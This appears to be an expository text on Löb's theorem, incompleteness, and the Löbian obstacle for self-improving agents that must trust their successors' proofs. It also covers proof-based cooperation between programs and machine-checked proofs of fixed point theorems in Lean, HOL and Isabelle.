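Let □φ be the sentence "T proves φ", where T is a theory whose axioms a program can list. Löb's theorem assumes three facts about T, called the derivability conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because checking a proof is a finite computation that T can carry out, and the second because one can join two proofs into one. The third condition is that T proves the first about itself.

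Löb's theorem states that if T proves □C → C, then T proves C. So T can prove "if C is provable in T, then C is true" only when T can prove C itself. The proof starts by using the diagonal lemma to get a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → C).

- By conditions 1 and 2, T proves □L → □(□L → C), and hence □L → (□□L → □C).
- By condition 3, T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □C.
- Since T proves □C → C, it also proves □L → C, which is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
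- By condition 1, T proves □L, and therefore C.

If C is the sentence 0 = 1, then □C → C means that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Grobner (2026) states in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that the three conditions hold for theories containing IΣ₁ and, with the usual codings, already for those containing EFA. The third condition may fail in Q, but Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent extension of Q with listable axioms, including Q itself, proves its own consistency. According to Pakhomov, the main step of the proof is to take a theory that violates Gödel's theorem and find inside it another theory that also violates the theorem but satisfies all three conditions.

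The first condition is enough to show that a consistent T cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, which is a stronger requirement than proving its own consistency. In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) supposes that T does prove every such sentence, and takes a sentence γ for which T proves γ ↔ ¬□γ. Then T proves both □γ → γ and □γ → ¬γ, so it proves ¬□γ, and hence γ. By condition 1 it also proves □γ, so T is inconsistent.

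### An agent that must approve its successor

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that has a safe default action and a clever component it does not fully trust. The component may propose another action, with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

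The agent can trust any specific proof it has. For any particular d and φ, T proves "if d is a proof of φ, then φ". This is because T proves φ if d is a proof of φ, and otherwise T can show by computation that d is not one. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this principle explicit reflection and traces it to a 1938 lecture by Gödel.

The difficulty arises when the proposed action replaces the agent with a successor of the same design, which will check proofs in a theory T′. The agent does not know which proofs the successor will find, so to show that the successor will do at least as well as its default, the agent has to prove in T that any action T′ proves to be at least as good as the default really is. If T′ is T and T can prove this, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the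 default the worst policy available. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

The agent cannot avoid the problem by predicting the successor's decisions one at a time. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes an argument by Fallenstein and Soares that an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so the agent must reason about it in general terms. They doubt that real agents will rely entirely on formal proofs, but consider proofs the best available model of such general reasoning.

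Adding the missing principle as an axiom makes T inconsistent and also leads to bad decisions. In the button example from the previous section, an agent could reason that if it does not press the button today, tomorrow it will either press it or have a proof that someone will press it later. So it waits, and reasons the same way every day. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent using ordinary set theory (ZFC) cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button.

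### PA can vouch for WKL0

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. PA proves that WKL0 is consistent, by the following steps.

By Sieg's procedure from the section on weak arithmetic, any proof of 0 = 1 in WKL0 would yield a proof of 0 = 1 in PRA, and PRA proves that the procedure works. So does PA, which is stronger. It remains to show in PA that PRA is consistent. Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection*, cite a 1968 theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that PA is equivalent to PRA plus uniform reflection for PRA. Uniform reflection consists of the statements

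∀x (if PRA proves φ(x), then φ(x)),

one for each formula φ. Taking 0 = 1 for φ shows that PRA is consistent, and hence that WKL0 is.

Besides consistency, the same steps show that any Π⁰₂ statement WKL0 proves, such as "this program halts on every input", is true. Sieg's procedure turns the WKL0 proof into a proof in PRA, and the statement then follows by uniform reflection. PA therefore proves "if WKL0 proves φ, then φ" for every Π⁰₂ statement φ. An agent reasoning in PA can approve a successor that reasons in WKL0 and acts on such statements, without seeing any of the successor's proofs.

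WKL0 cannot do this for itself, because it satisfies the derivability conditions. It cannot even prove that PRA is consistent. If it did, it would also prove its own consistency, because it proves that Sieg's procedure works. Replacing WKL0 with RCA0 does not help, because PRA proves that if one of the two is consistent, so is the other.

WKL0 proves that EFA is consistent. Cordón–Franco and colleagues report a theorem of Lev Beklemishev that EFA plus uniform reflection for Σ⁰₂ statements (those of the form "there is an m such that for all n", followed by a checkable condition) is equivalent to IΣ₁, which is contained in RCA0 and therefore in WKL0. Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed that EFA does not prove the consistency of Q, so the chain of consistency proofs from PA to WKL0 to EFA does not continue to Q.

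### Why consistency is not enough

If an agent acts only on Π⁰₁ statements, such as "the reactor never overheats", the consistency of its theory is enough to ensure that the statements it proves are true. If one were false, there would be a counterexample. The theory could prove this by computation, contradicting its proof of the statement.

To act safely on a proof that something exists or will happen, an agent needs its theory to be sound at least for statements of that kind, meaning that every such statement the theory proves is true. Consistency does not guarantee this. Let S be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is consistent if PA is. But S proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually succeed, which is false. An agent using S might start the search and wait forever for the result.

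Philosophers disagree about whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness. Halbach discusses the implicit commitment thesis, according to which it does, even though the theory does not prove its own soundness. The theory S is a test case because it proves its own inconsistency, so anyone who accepted both S and its soundness would accept a contradiction. Halbach does not exempt such theories, because people must be able to tell whether the thesis applies to a theory they accept. But Halbach also insists that soundness needs a proof, and notes that logicians have made bad mistakes even in writing down the rules of a logical calculus.

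Unlike RCA0, WKL0 proves Gödel's completeness theorem, that every consistent theory in a countable language has a model. Over RCA0, this theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma. To prove it from the lemma, we list all sentences φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … and let a 0-1 sequence stand for choosing either φᵢ or its negation for each i. A sequence of length k belongs to the tree if none of the first k possible proofs derives a contradiction from the axioms and these choices. If the theory is consistent, the tree is infinite, and by weak König's lemma it has a path, which gives a complete consistent theory. If we add a name for each object the theory requires to exist before listing the sentences, we can build the objects of the model from these names.

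An agent using WKL0 can therefore prove that EFA has a model. It can prove only that WKL0 has a model if WKL0 is consistent. The completeness theorem gives a model of any consistent theory, but it does not prove that the theory is consistent. Having a model also does not make a theory sound. The theory S has models in which an infinite number counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction, although it does not code an actual proof.

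### How long a chain of successors can be

The simplest way around the Löbian obstacle is to start with a strong theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, and so on, but Fallenstein and Soares note that no more rewrites are possible after the seventh.

They also report a better result by Fallenstein. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each proving that the next is sound for Π⁰₁ statements, so the rewrites never have to stop. The following construction gives such a sequence if ZFC is consistent.

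Let Con⁰ be the sentence 0 = 0, and let Conᵏ⁺¹ be the sentence "PA + Conᵏ is consistent". The theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom

if p is the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Conᵖ⁻ⁿ.

No such p exists, so the axiom is true. To show that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, we reason in Tₙ and consider two cases.

- Suppose p exists. A computation shows that p > n, so Conᵖ⁻ⁿ means that PA + Conᵖ⁻ⁿ⁻¹ is consistent. This theory can confirm by a computation which number p is, so it proves the axiom of Tₙ₊₁. Therefore Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
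- Suppose p does not exist, so that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves by induction that Conᵏ is true for every k, so it proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁. Again Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

As with the reactor, consistency implies soundness for Π⁰₁ statements, and Tₙ can carry out that argument too.

An agent using T₀ can therefore approve a successor using T₁, which can approve one using T₂, and so on, and they can trust one another's proofs that something bad never happens. The argument for putting off pressing the button fails because "someone will eventually press the button" is not a Π⁰₁ statement. Fallenstein and Soares show that this kind of trust also covers comparisons of total reward if later rewards count for less. After any time t, the remaining rewards can add at most a known amount. An action is therefore at least as good as the default exactly when, for all t and t′, its reward up to t plus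 this amount is at least the default's reward up to t′.

For stronger kinds of soundness, the chain has to end. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ statement it proves is true. *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis* (Walsh, 2020) proves that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA₀ in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a different method, parametric polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same theory. The theory has a constant κ for an unspecified natural number and, for each formula φ, the axiom "if this theory proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1)". These axioms are true whatever number κ is. If κ is 0, they are trivially true, and if κ is some n > 0, they only require the theory's theorems to be true when κ is n − 1. However, the theory cannot prove κ > 0, so an agent has to act on conclusions of the form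 "if κ > 0, then φ".

*Vingean Reflection*, an online discussion of open problems, counts this method among the solutions to both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. One question it leaves open is whether an agent can trust its own reasoning the way it trusts any other reliable process in the world.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's theorem does not cover Dan Willard's theories of arithmetic, which are consistent and prove their own consistency, even with the usual definition of a proof. They cannot prove that every number n has a successor n + 1, and Robert Solovay's extension of Pudlák's theorem shows that no theory of this kind can. Pakhomov notes that some of Willard's axioms also come from the diagonal lemma. An axiom stating that its own theory is consistent gives no independent reason to believe that the theory is consistent.

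Pakhomov found a more natural example, a set theory called H₍<ω₎. One axiom is that sets with the same members are equal, and another is that any property picks out a subset of a given set. A third describes a function that takes each set x to the first level of the set-theoretic hierarchy that includes x, where each level consists of all subsets of the level before it. Finally, for each natural number n there is an axiom that n exists.

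The consistency argument is that any single proof p uses only finitely many axioms, and some finite level of the hierarchy satisfies them all, so p cannot lead to a contradiction. The size of this finite model is at most a tower of exponentials of height about p. EFA cannot prove that such a tower exists for every p, but it can prove that if the tower exists, p is not a proof of a contradiction. Pakhomov shows that this is enough for a version of the theory in higher-order logic to prove its own consistency, because that version proves a Π⁰₁ statement exactly when EFA proves the statement for all numbers x for which a tower of height x exists. A similar argument works for H₍<ω₎ itself.

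H₍<ω₎ again has to give up the successor function. It proves that each particular number exists, but not that one can always add 1. It also cannot prove that the ordered pairs from any two sets form a set. An agent using this theory could not prove that a clock can always advance by one more second, so it could hardly plan for an unlimited future.

A system that proves its own consistency still faces the Löbian obstacle, which concerns soundness. Willard proved a version of Löb's theorem for theories without a total successor function. If such a theory is consistent and proves enough facts about subtraction and division, it cannot prove "if I prove φ, then φ" for every φ.

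### Does PA prove its own consistency after all?

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. The usual consistency sentence for PA, Con(PA), states that no x is a proof of 0 = 1. In some models of PA, "no x" also covers infinite numbers, which code no actual proofs. Artemov therefore considers Con(PA) too strong and instead expresses consistency as an infinite list of statements, "n is not a proof of 0 = 1", one for each ordinary number n.

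*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines a proof of such a list as a program s, called a selector, together with a proof in PA that for every x, s(x) is a PA proof of the statement about x. Artemov's selector first finds how complex the formulas in the proof x are. PA cannot define truth for all formulas, but it can for formulas up to any fixed complexity. The selector uses a definition that covers the formulas in x to write out a proof that every line of x is true, and therefore that x does not end in 0 = 1.

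Grobner extends the method to ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, but also describes a much simpler selector that works for any theory T containing EFA. Given x, it checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If not, it writes out the check as a proof in T. If so, it derives "x is not a proof of 0 = 1" from the contradiction. This selector exists even if T is inconsistent, so the existence of a selector is not evidence that T is consistent. Artemov and Grobner both therefore require the selector to follow a genuine argument for consistency. Artemov adds that Gödel's theorem requires a similar judgment, because PA proves some contrived versions of its consistency sentence.

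A selector proof also does not let an agent conclude that no x is a contradiction. It shows that for every x, PA proves that x is not a contradiction. The agent would still need to know that what PA proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules out proving this in PA.

A selector proof in PA that some theory W is consistent implies only that PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). Reasoning in PA, suppose that x is a proof of 0 = 1 in W. Then PA proves by computation that x is such a proof, but by the selector proof PA also proves that it is not, so PA is inconsistent. If W is PA itself, the implication is trivial. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) suggests using selector proofs to prove relative consistency results. The implication also explains an observation by Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), since PA + Con(PA) would then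 prove its own consistency.

Artemov concludes that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. This is true for checking proofs the agent already has, but explicit reflection already allowed that. The result does not help an agent approve a successor whose proofs do not exist yet.

### Cooperation by proof search

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and several coauthors studied programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

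Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let A and B be the sentences that the first and the second cooperate. It might seem that each waits for the other and both defect. But PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. So if PA proves that both cooperate, then both do:

□(A ∧ B) → (□B ∧ □A) → (A ∧ B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. This works even if the programs look quite different, as long as PA proves what each does. A program that always defects cannot exploit FairBot, which would cooperate with it only if PA proved a false statement.

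Löb's theorem leaves mutual cooperation as the only outcome for the two FairBots, but a fixed point of the other kind would not determine the outcome. Suppose that each player instead asks a reflective oracle whether the other cooperates with probability above 1/2, then cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if it is no. As with the two drivers, the outcome depends on the oracle. Both players cooperate under some reflective oracles and both defect under others.

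FairBot's search never ends if there is no proof, so a real program has to stop at some maximum proof length k. The third derivability condition may then fail, because a proof that a proof of length k exists may itself be longer than k. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that solves this problem by treating k as a variable. One fixed argument covers all values of k, and writing down a particular k takes only about log k symbols. For large enough k, the necessary proofs therefore fit within the limit, and the bounded FairBots cooperate. Some earlier programs cooperated only if the opponent's code was identical to their own, so renaming a single variable would have prevented cooperation.

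### Trust without proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (*Understanding Trust*, 2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility preserve their own properties over time. Their results concern several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

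Probabilities do not solve every problem of self-trust, since Christiano's probabilistic truth predicate is still subject to the procrastination paradox. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor has a more limited kind of self-trust. If it conditions on its probability for φ being above 0.9 on some later day, its current probability for φ is at least about 0.9, with an error that shrinks to 0 over time. The inductor thus relies on its future judgment without first proving that this judgment will be correct.

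## Can the proofs be checked by machine and used inside an agent?

An agent that acts on proofs needs a program to check them, such as a proof assistant. A person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The kernel of HOL Light has only about 400 lines of code, according to Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. Proof assistants have checked proofs of the theorems of Brouwer, Schauder, Kakutani and Nash, but the assistants use logics far stronger than WKL0.

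### The fixed point theorems in proof assistants

John Harrison proved Brouwer's theorem in the proof assistant HOL Light, as *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) reports. Robert Himmelmann then translated the proof into Isabelle, whose *Brouwer Fixpoint* credits both. The proof replaces Sperner's lemma with a similar counting lemma by Harold Kuhn. lean-eval's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, a page from a public benchmark for the proof assistant Lean, also lists a proof in Coq, now called Rocq. In *Brouwer's theorem*, on Lean's forum, metakuntyyy (2024) pointed to an older Lean proof and hoped to update it for use in game theory. That proof appears to use homology, which distinguishes a ball from its boundary by assigning algebraic objects to spaces.

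Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, prove both Brouwer's theorem and Nash's from a combinatorial theorem of Herbert Scarf. For a continuous map f of a simplex with n coordinates, they take the grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l. Each grid point x gets as its label some coordinate i with xᵢ ≤ f(x)ᵢ. There is always one, because the coordinates of x and of f(x) both add up to 1. Scarf's theorem then provides a "colorful room", a small set of grid points with a set C of labels such that

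- every label in C occurs in the room,
- any two points of the room differ by less than 2(n + 1)/l in each coordinate, and
- every coordinate outside C is below (n + 1)/l throughout the room.

The proof counts doors between rooms, much like the proof of Sperner's lemma. The rooms shrink as l grows. Lyu and Li choose a point from each room and take a subsequence that has the same C and converges to a point z. The coordinates of z outside C are 0, and f lowers none of the coordinates in C. Since the coordinates of z and of f(z) both add up to 1, f(z) = z. To reach Nash's theorem, they extend the result to products of simplices, one per player, and apply it to Nash's map.

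AI systems have also written such proofs. In March 2026, *Agent Hunt* reported that language model agents had derived Brouwer's theorem from facts about vector fields on the disk, in three proofs of 2,390, 3,729 and 1,564 lines. The result still depended on an unproved theorem about loops on the circle. By June, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* credited ByteDance's Seed Prover with complete Lean proofs of Brouwer's, Schauder's, Kakutani's and Nash's theorems. Three other AI systems had proved Schauder's theorem by June 1, according to lean-eval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, and Nash's by June 2. By autumn, Axiom Prover led the leaderboard with 264 solved problems, compared with 45 for the leader in June.

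lean-eval's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem* states that no earlier formalization of Nash's theorem turned up in any major assistant. But Lean users were already discussing one, also derived from Brouwer's theorem, in a thread from Morrison (2025), *Nash equilibrium in finite games (Using Brouwer fixed point)*. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) covers a different result, which derives equilibria from the existence of winning strategies and does not involve mixed strategies.

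Most of these proofs are separate projects. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has 220,675 theorems, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. But when lean-eval posted its problems, Mathlib contained only part of the work on Sperner's lemma, and a proof of Brouwer's theorem was still awaiting acceptance. Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof that reflective oracles or logical inductors exist. Such a proof could now build on the Lean versions of Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems.

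### Why a checked proof does not show that weak axioms are enough

In Lean, a set of natural numbers is a function that assigns a proposition to each number. Every formula therefore defines a set, even if it quantifies over all sets of numbers, and induction works for every property. Lean's basic rules include far more comprehension and induction than ACA0. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent when we add the assumption that any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

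An example of this strength is Borel determinacy, which greatly extends the open determinacy theorem from the section on games. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2026) gives a complete proof. Harvey Friedman showed that even full second-order arithmetic cannot prove this theorem. HOL, the logic of HOL Light, is weaker than ZFC but can also prove that full second-order arithmetic is consistent.

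Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but the list does not show whether WKL0 would be enough, because comprehension is part of Lean's rules and would not appear on the list. Reservoir, Lean's index of packages, describes a tool that compares a submitted proof with a given problem. The tool guarantees that the proof has the right statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel.

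A reader can still examine the argument by hand. Lyu and Li do not discuss weak axioms, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on the outline of each part.

| Part of the Lean proof | Lines | Axioms that the argument uses |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf's theorem | 2,600 | RCA0 |
| Brouwer's theorem for a simplex | 794 | ACA0 |
| Extension to products of simplices | 671 | RCA0, given the theorem for a simplex |
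| Nash's theorem | 584 | RCA0, given the theorem for products |
| Lemmas about simplices | 119 | RCA0 |

The 794-line proof uses ACA0 to extract a convergent subsequence. A direct translation would therefore use a stronger axiom than Brouwer's theorem needs. Harrison's proof ends differently. If f had no fixed point, it would move every point by at least some distance d > 0, and a sufficiently fine grid then gives a contradiction. This step needs only uniform continuity and the minimum principle, both of which WKL0 proves. The kernels accept both proofs, but only Harrison's outline shows that WKL0 is enough.

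### What a formalization in second-order arithmetic would require

To check by machine that WKL0 proves Brouwer's theorem, one has to formalize WKL0 itself. One method is to define the formulas and proofs of second-order arithmetic as data in Lean and construct a proof of Brouwer's theorem from WKL0's axioms. Another is to show in Lean that Brouwer's theorem is true in every model of WKL0. Gödel's completeness theorem then implies that a proof in WKL0 exists, but this method does not produce it.

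Both methods rule out most of Mathlib's analysis. The course notes *Doing Reverse Mathematics* explain that one has to respect the limits on induction and comprehension and encode every structure in second-order arithmetic. Covering the reversal would require formalizing Orevkov's construction in the same way, using only RCA0.

*From foundations to applications* (2026) defines ω-models as models with the ordinary natural numbers. Considering only these models would be easier, and they are enough to separate RCA0 from weak König's lemma, as in the first section. But a statement can be true in every ω-model of WKL0 without being provable in WKL0, because every ω-model satisfies induction for all formulas, while WKL0 has induction only for Σ⁰₁ formulas.

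There seems to be no machine-checked proof that Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA0. A possible starting point for writing one is Foundation, a Lean library that treats logics and theories of arithmetic as objects of study. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the library includes the completeness theorem and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

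### Storing a proof and checking it

One way to build a theorem into an agent is to give the agent a proof and a checker. Checking is fast. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest checker verifies all of Mathlib, a 5.9-gigabyte file, in 63 seconds.

A proof in a weak theory requires the agent to accept fewer axioms, though it is no easier to check and may be much longer. If an agent accepts WKL0 but doubts that inaccessible cardinals are consistent, a Lean proof shows it only that the theorem holds if Lean's logic is sound. A proof in WKL0 would remove that condition.

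The agent also has to know that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For example, lean-eval's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* states the result using the benchmark's own definition of upper semicontinuity. A kernel would accept a valid proof even if this definition were wrong.

### Running an algorithm from the proof

An agent may need an actual forecast rather than a proof that one exists. No program can extract exact fixed points from these proofs in general, because Baigger's map has no computable fixed point. But the finite part of Lyu and Li's proof yields approximate ones.

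Let x be any point of a colorful room, and suppose each coordinate of f varies by less than δ within the room. For each i in C, the room contains a point whose coordinate i does not fall, so coordinate i of x falls by less than δ + 2(n + 1)/l. A coordinate outside C is below (n + 1)/l, so it cannot fall by more than that. The coordinate changes sum to 0, so no coordinate rises by more than (n − 1)(δ + 2(n + 1)/l).

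For the bridge forecast, the two coordinates are the chances of a jam and of no jam, so n = 2. Points of a room differ by less than 6/l, and f halves differences, so we can take δ = 3/l. Every point of the room is then a forecast that f moves by less than 9/l, which is 0.01 when l = 900. A program can find the room by trying all small sets of grid points. If it has only approximate values of f, it has to choose the labels with a small tolerance, as in Kawai's proof.

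Friedman's conservation theorem implies that any proof in WKL0 that such approximations exist yields a primitive recursive program that computes them. A Lean proof of the same statement shows that a search for the approximations will end, but the running time might grow faster than any primitive recursive function.

### Reasoning about agents that include oneself

An agent can also reason in WKL0. It can then prove the earlier results about reflective oracles and apply them to itself and the agents it meets, without needing a theory as strong as Lean's. By Löb's theorem, however, it cannot prove in WKL0 that whatever WKL0 proves is true.

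Because WKL0 is weak, another system can more easily provide this assurance. WKL0's axioms are true of the natural numbers and their sets, and both Lean and HOL can define truth for second-order arithmetic. Either system can therefore prove "if WKL0 proves φ, then φ" for every φ, without additional axioms. PA can do this only for simpler statements, as explained in the previous section.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tried to get around the Löbian obstacle inside a working proof assistant, HOL4, so that an agent could trust successors that use the same logic as the agent itself. Their work does not involve Brouwer's theorem.

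Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish outer HOL, the logic in which HOL4 reasons, from inner HOL, a copy of that logic defined as data inside outer HOL. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* that, if a suitable universe of sets exists, every theorem of inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL. Outer HOL cannot prove that such a universe exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar derive the universe's existence from the assumption that some type μ has the size of an inaccessible cardinal.

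A model alone is not enough, because a sentence of inner HOL might mean something different in the model than the corresponding sentence means in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote a program that takes a sentence φ and builds a model in which numbers, functions and user-defined terms have their usual meanings. Working upward from the smallest parts of φ, the program proves that φ is true in the model exactly when φ is true outside it. Together with the earlier soundness theorem, this gives

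if inner HOL proves φ, then φ,

provided that μ is inaccessible and larger than HOL's basic infinite type. The program works for any φ that does not mention μ. It consists of about 1,800 lines of code and uses about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

### An operating system that can replace itself

As an application, Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install new versions of itself. If updates cannot change the part that checks safety proofs, proving once that this part is reliable is enough. If they can, each version has to trust proofs about versions that will trust further proofs. The reflection principle does not allow this, because outer HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal that proofs in inner HOL cannot assume.

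Their solution resembles the method with the unspecified number κ in the previous section. Let L(0) be the assumption that μ is at least as large as HOL's basic infinite type. Let L(t + 1) be the assumption that μ is inaccessible and has a smaller subset that satisfies L(t). Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system demands a proof in inner HOL that

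for all t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar show in outer HOL that if such a proof exists, then for all t, L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). The conclusion assumes one more inaccessible cardinal than the proof did, but the initial version v₀ also installs one more update than v. If v₀ behaves safely until its first update, and every version it can install is safe for t updates, then v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates. So for all t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v₀), the same condition that v₀ imposes on its successors. The same argument applies to each successor, so the number of updates has no fixed limit.

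To prove unconditionally that v₀ is safe, one still has to assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar derive this from a Mahlo cardinal, which is much larger than the first inaccessible cardinal. The weaker assumption of an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals below it is enough. They left building an actual self-modifying system to future work.

They also describe Milawa, a proof assistant that avoids such assumptions by imposing a stricter condition. It accepts a new proof checker only when given a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. Conservation theorems provide proofs of this kind. A checker for RCA0 could use Avigad's translation to justify accepting WKL0 proofs of Π¹₁ statements, because RCA0 can verify that the translation works. This upgrade would not cover Brouwer's theorem for the square, which is not a Π¹₁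 statement.
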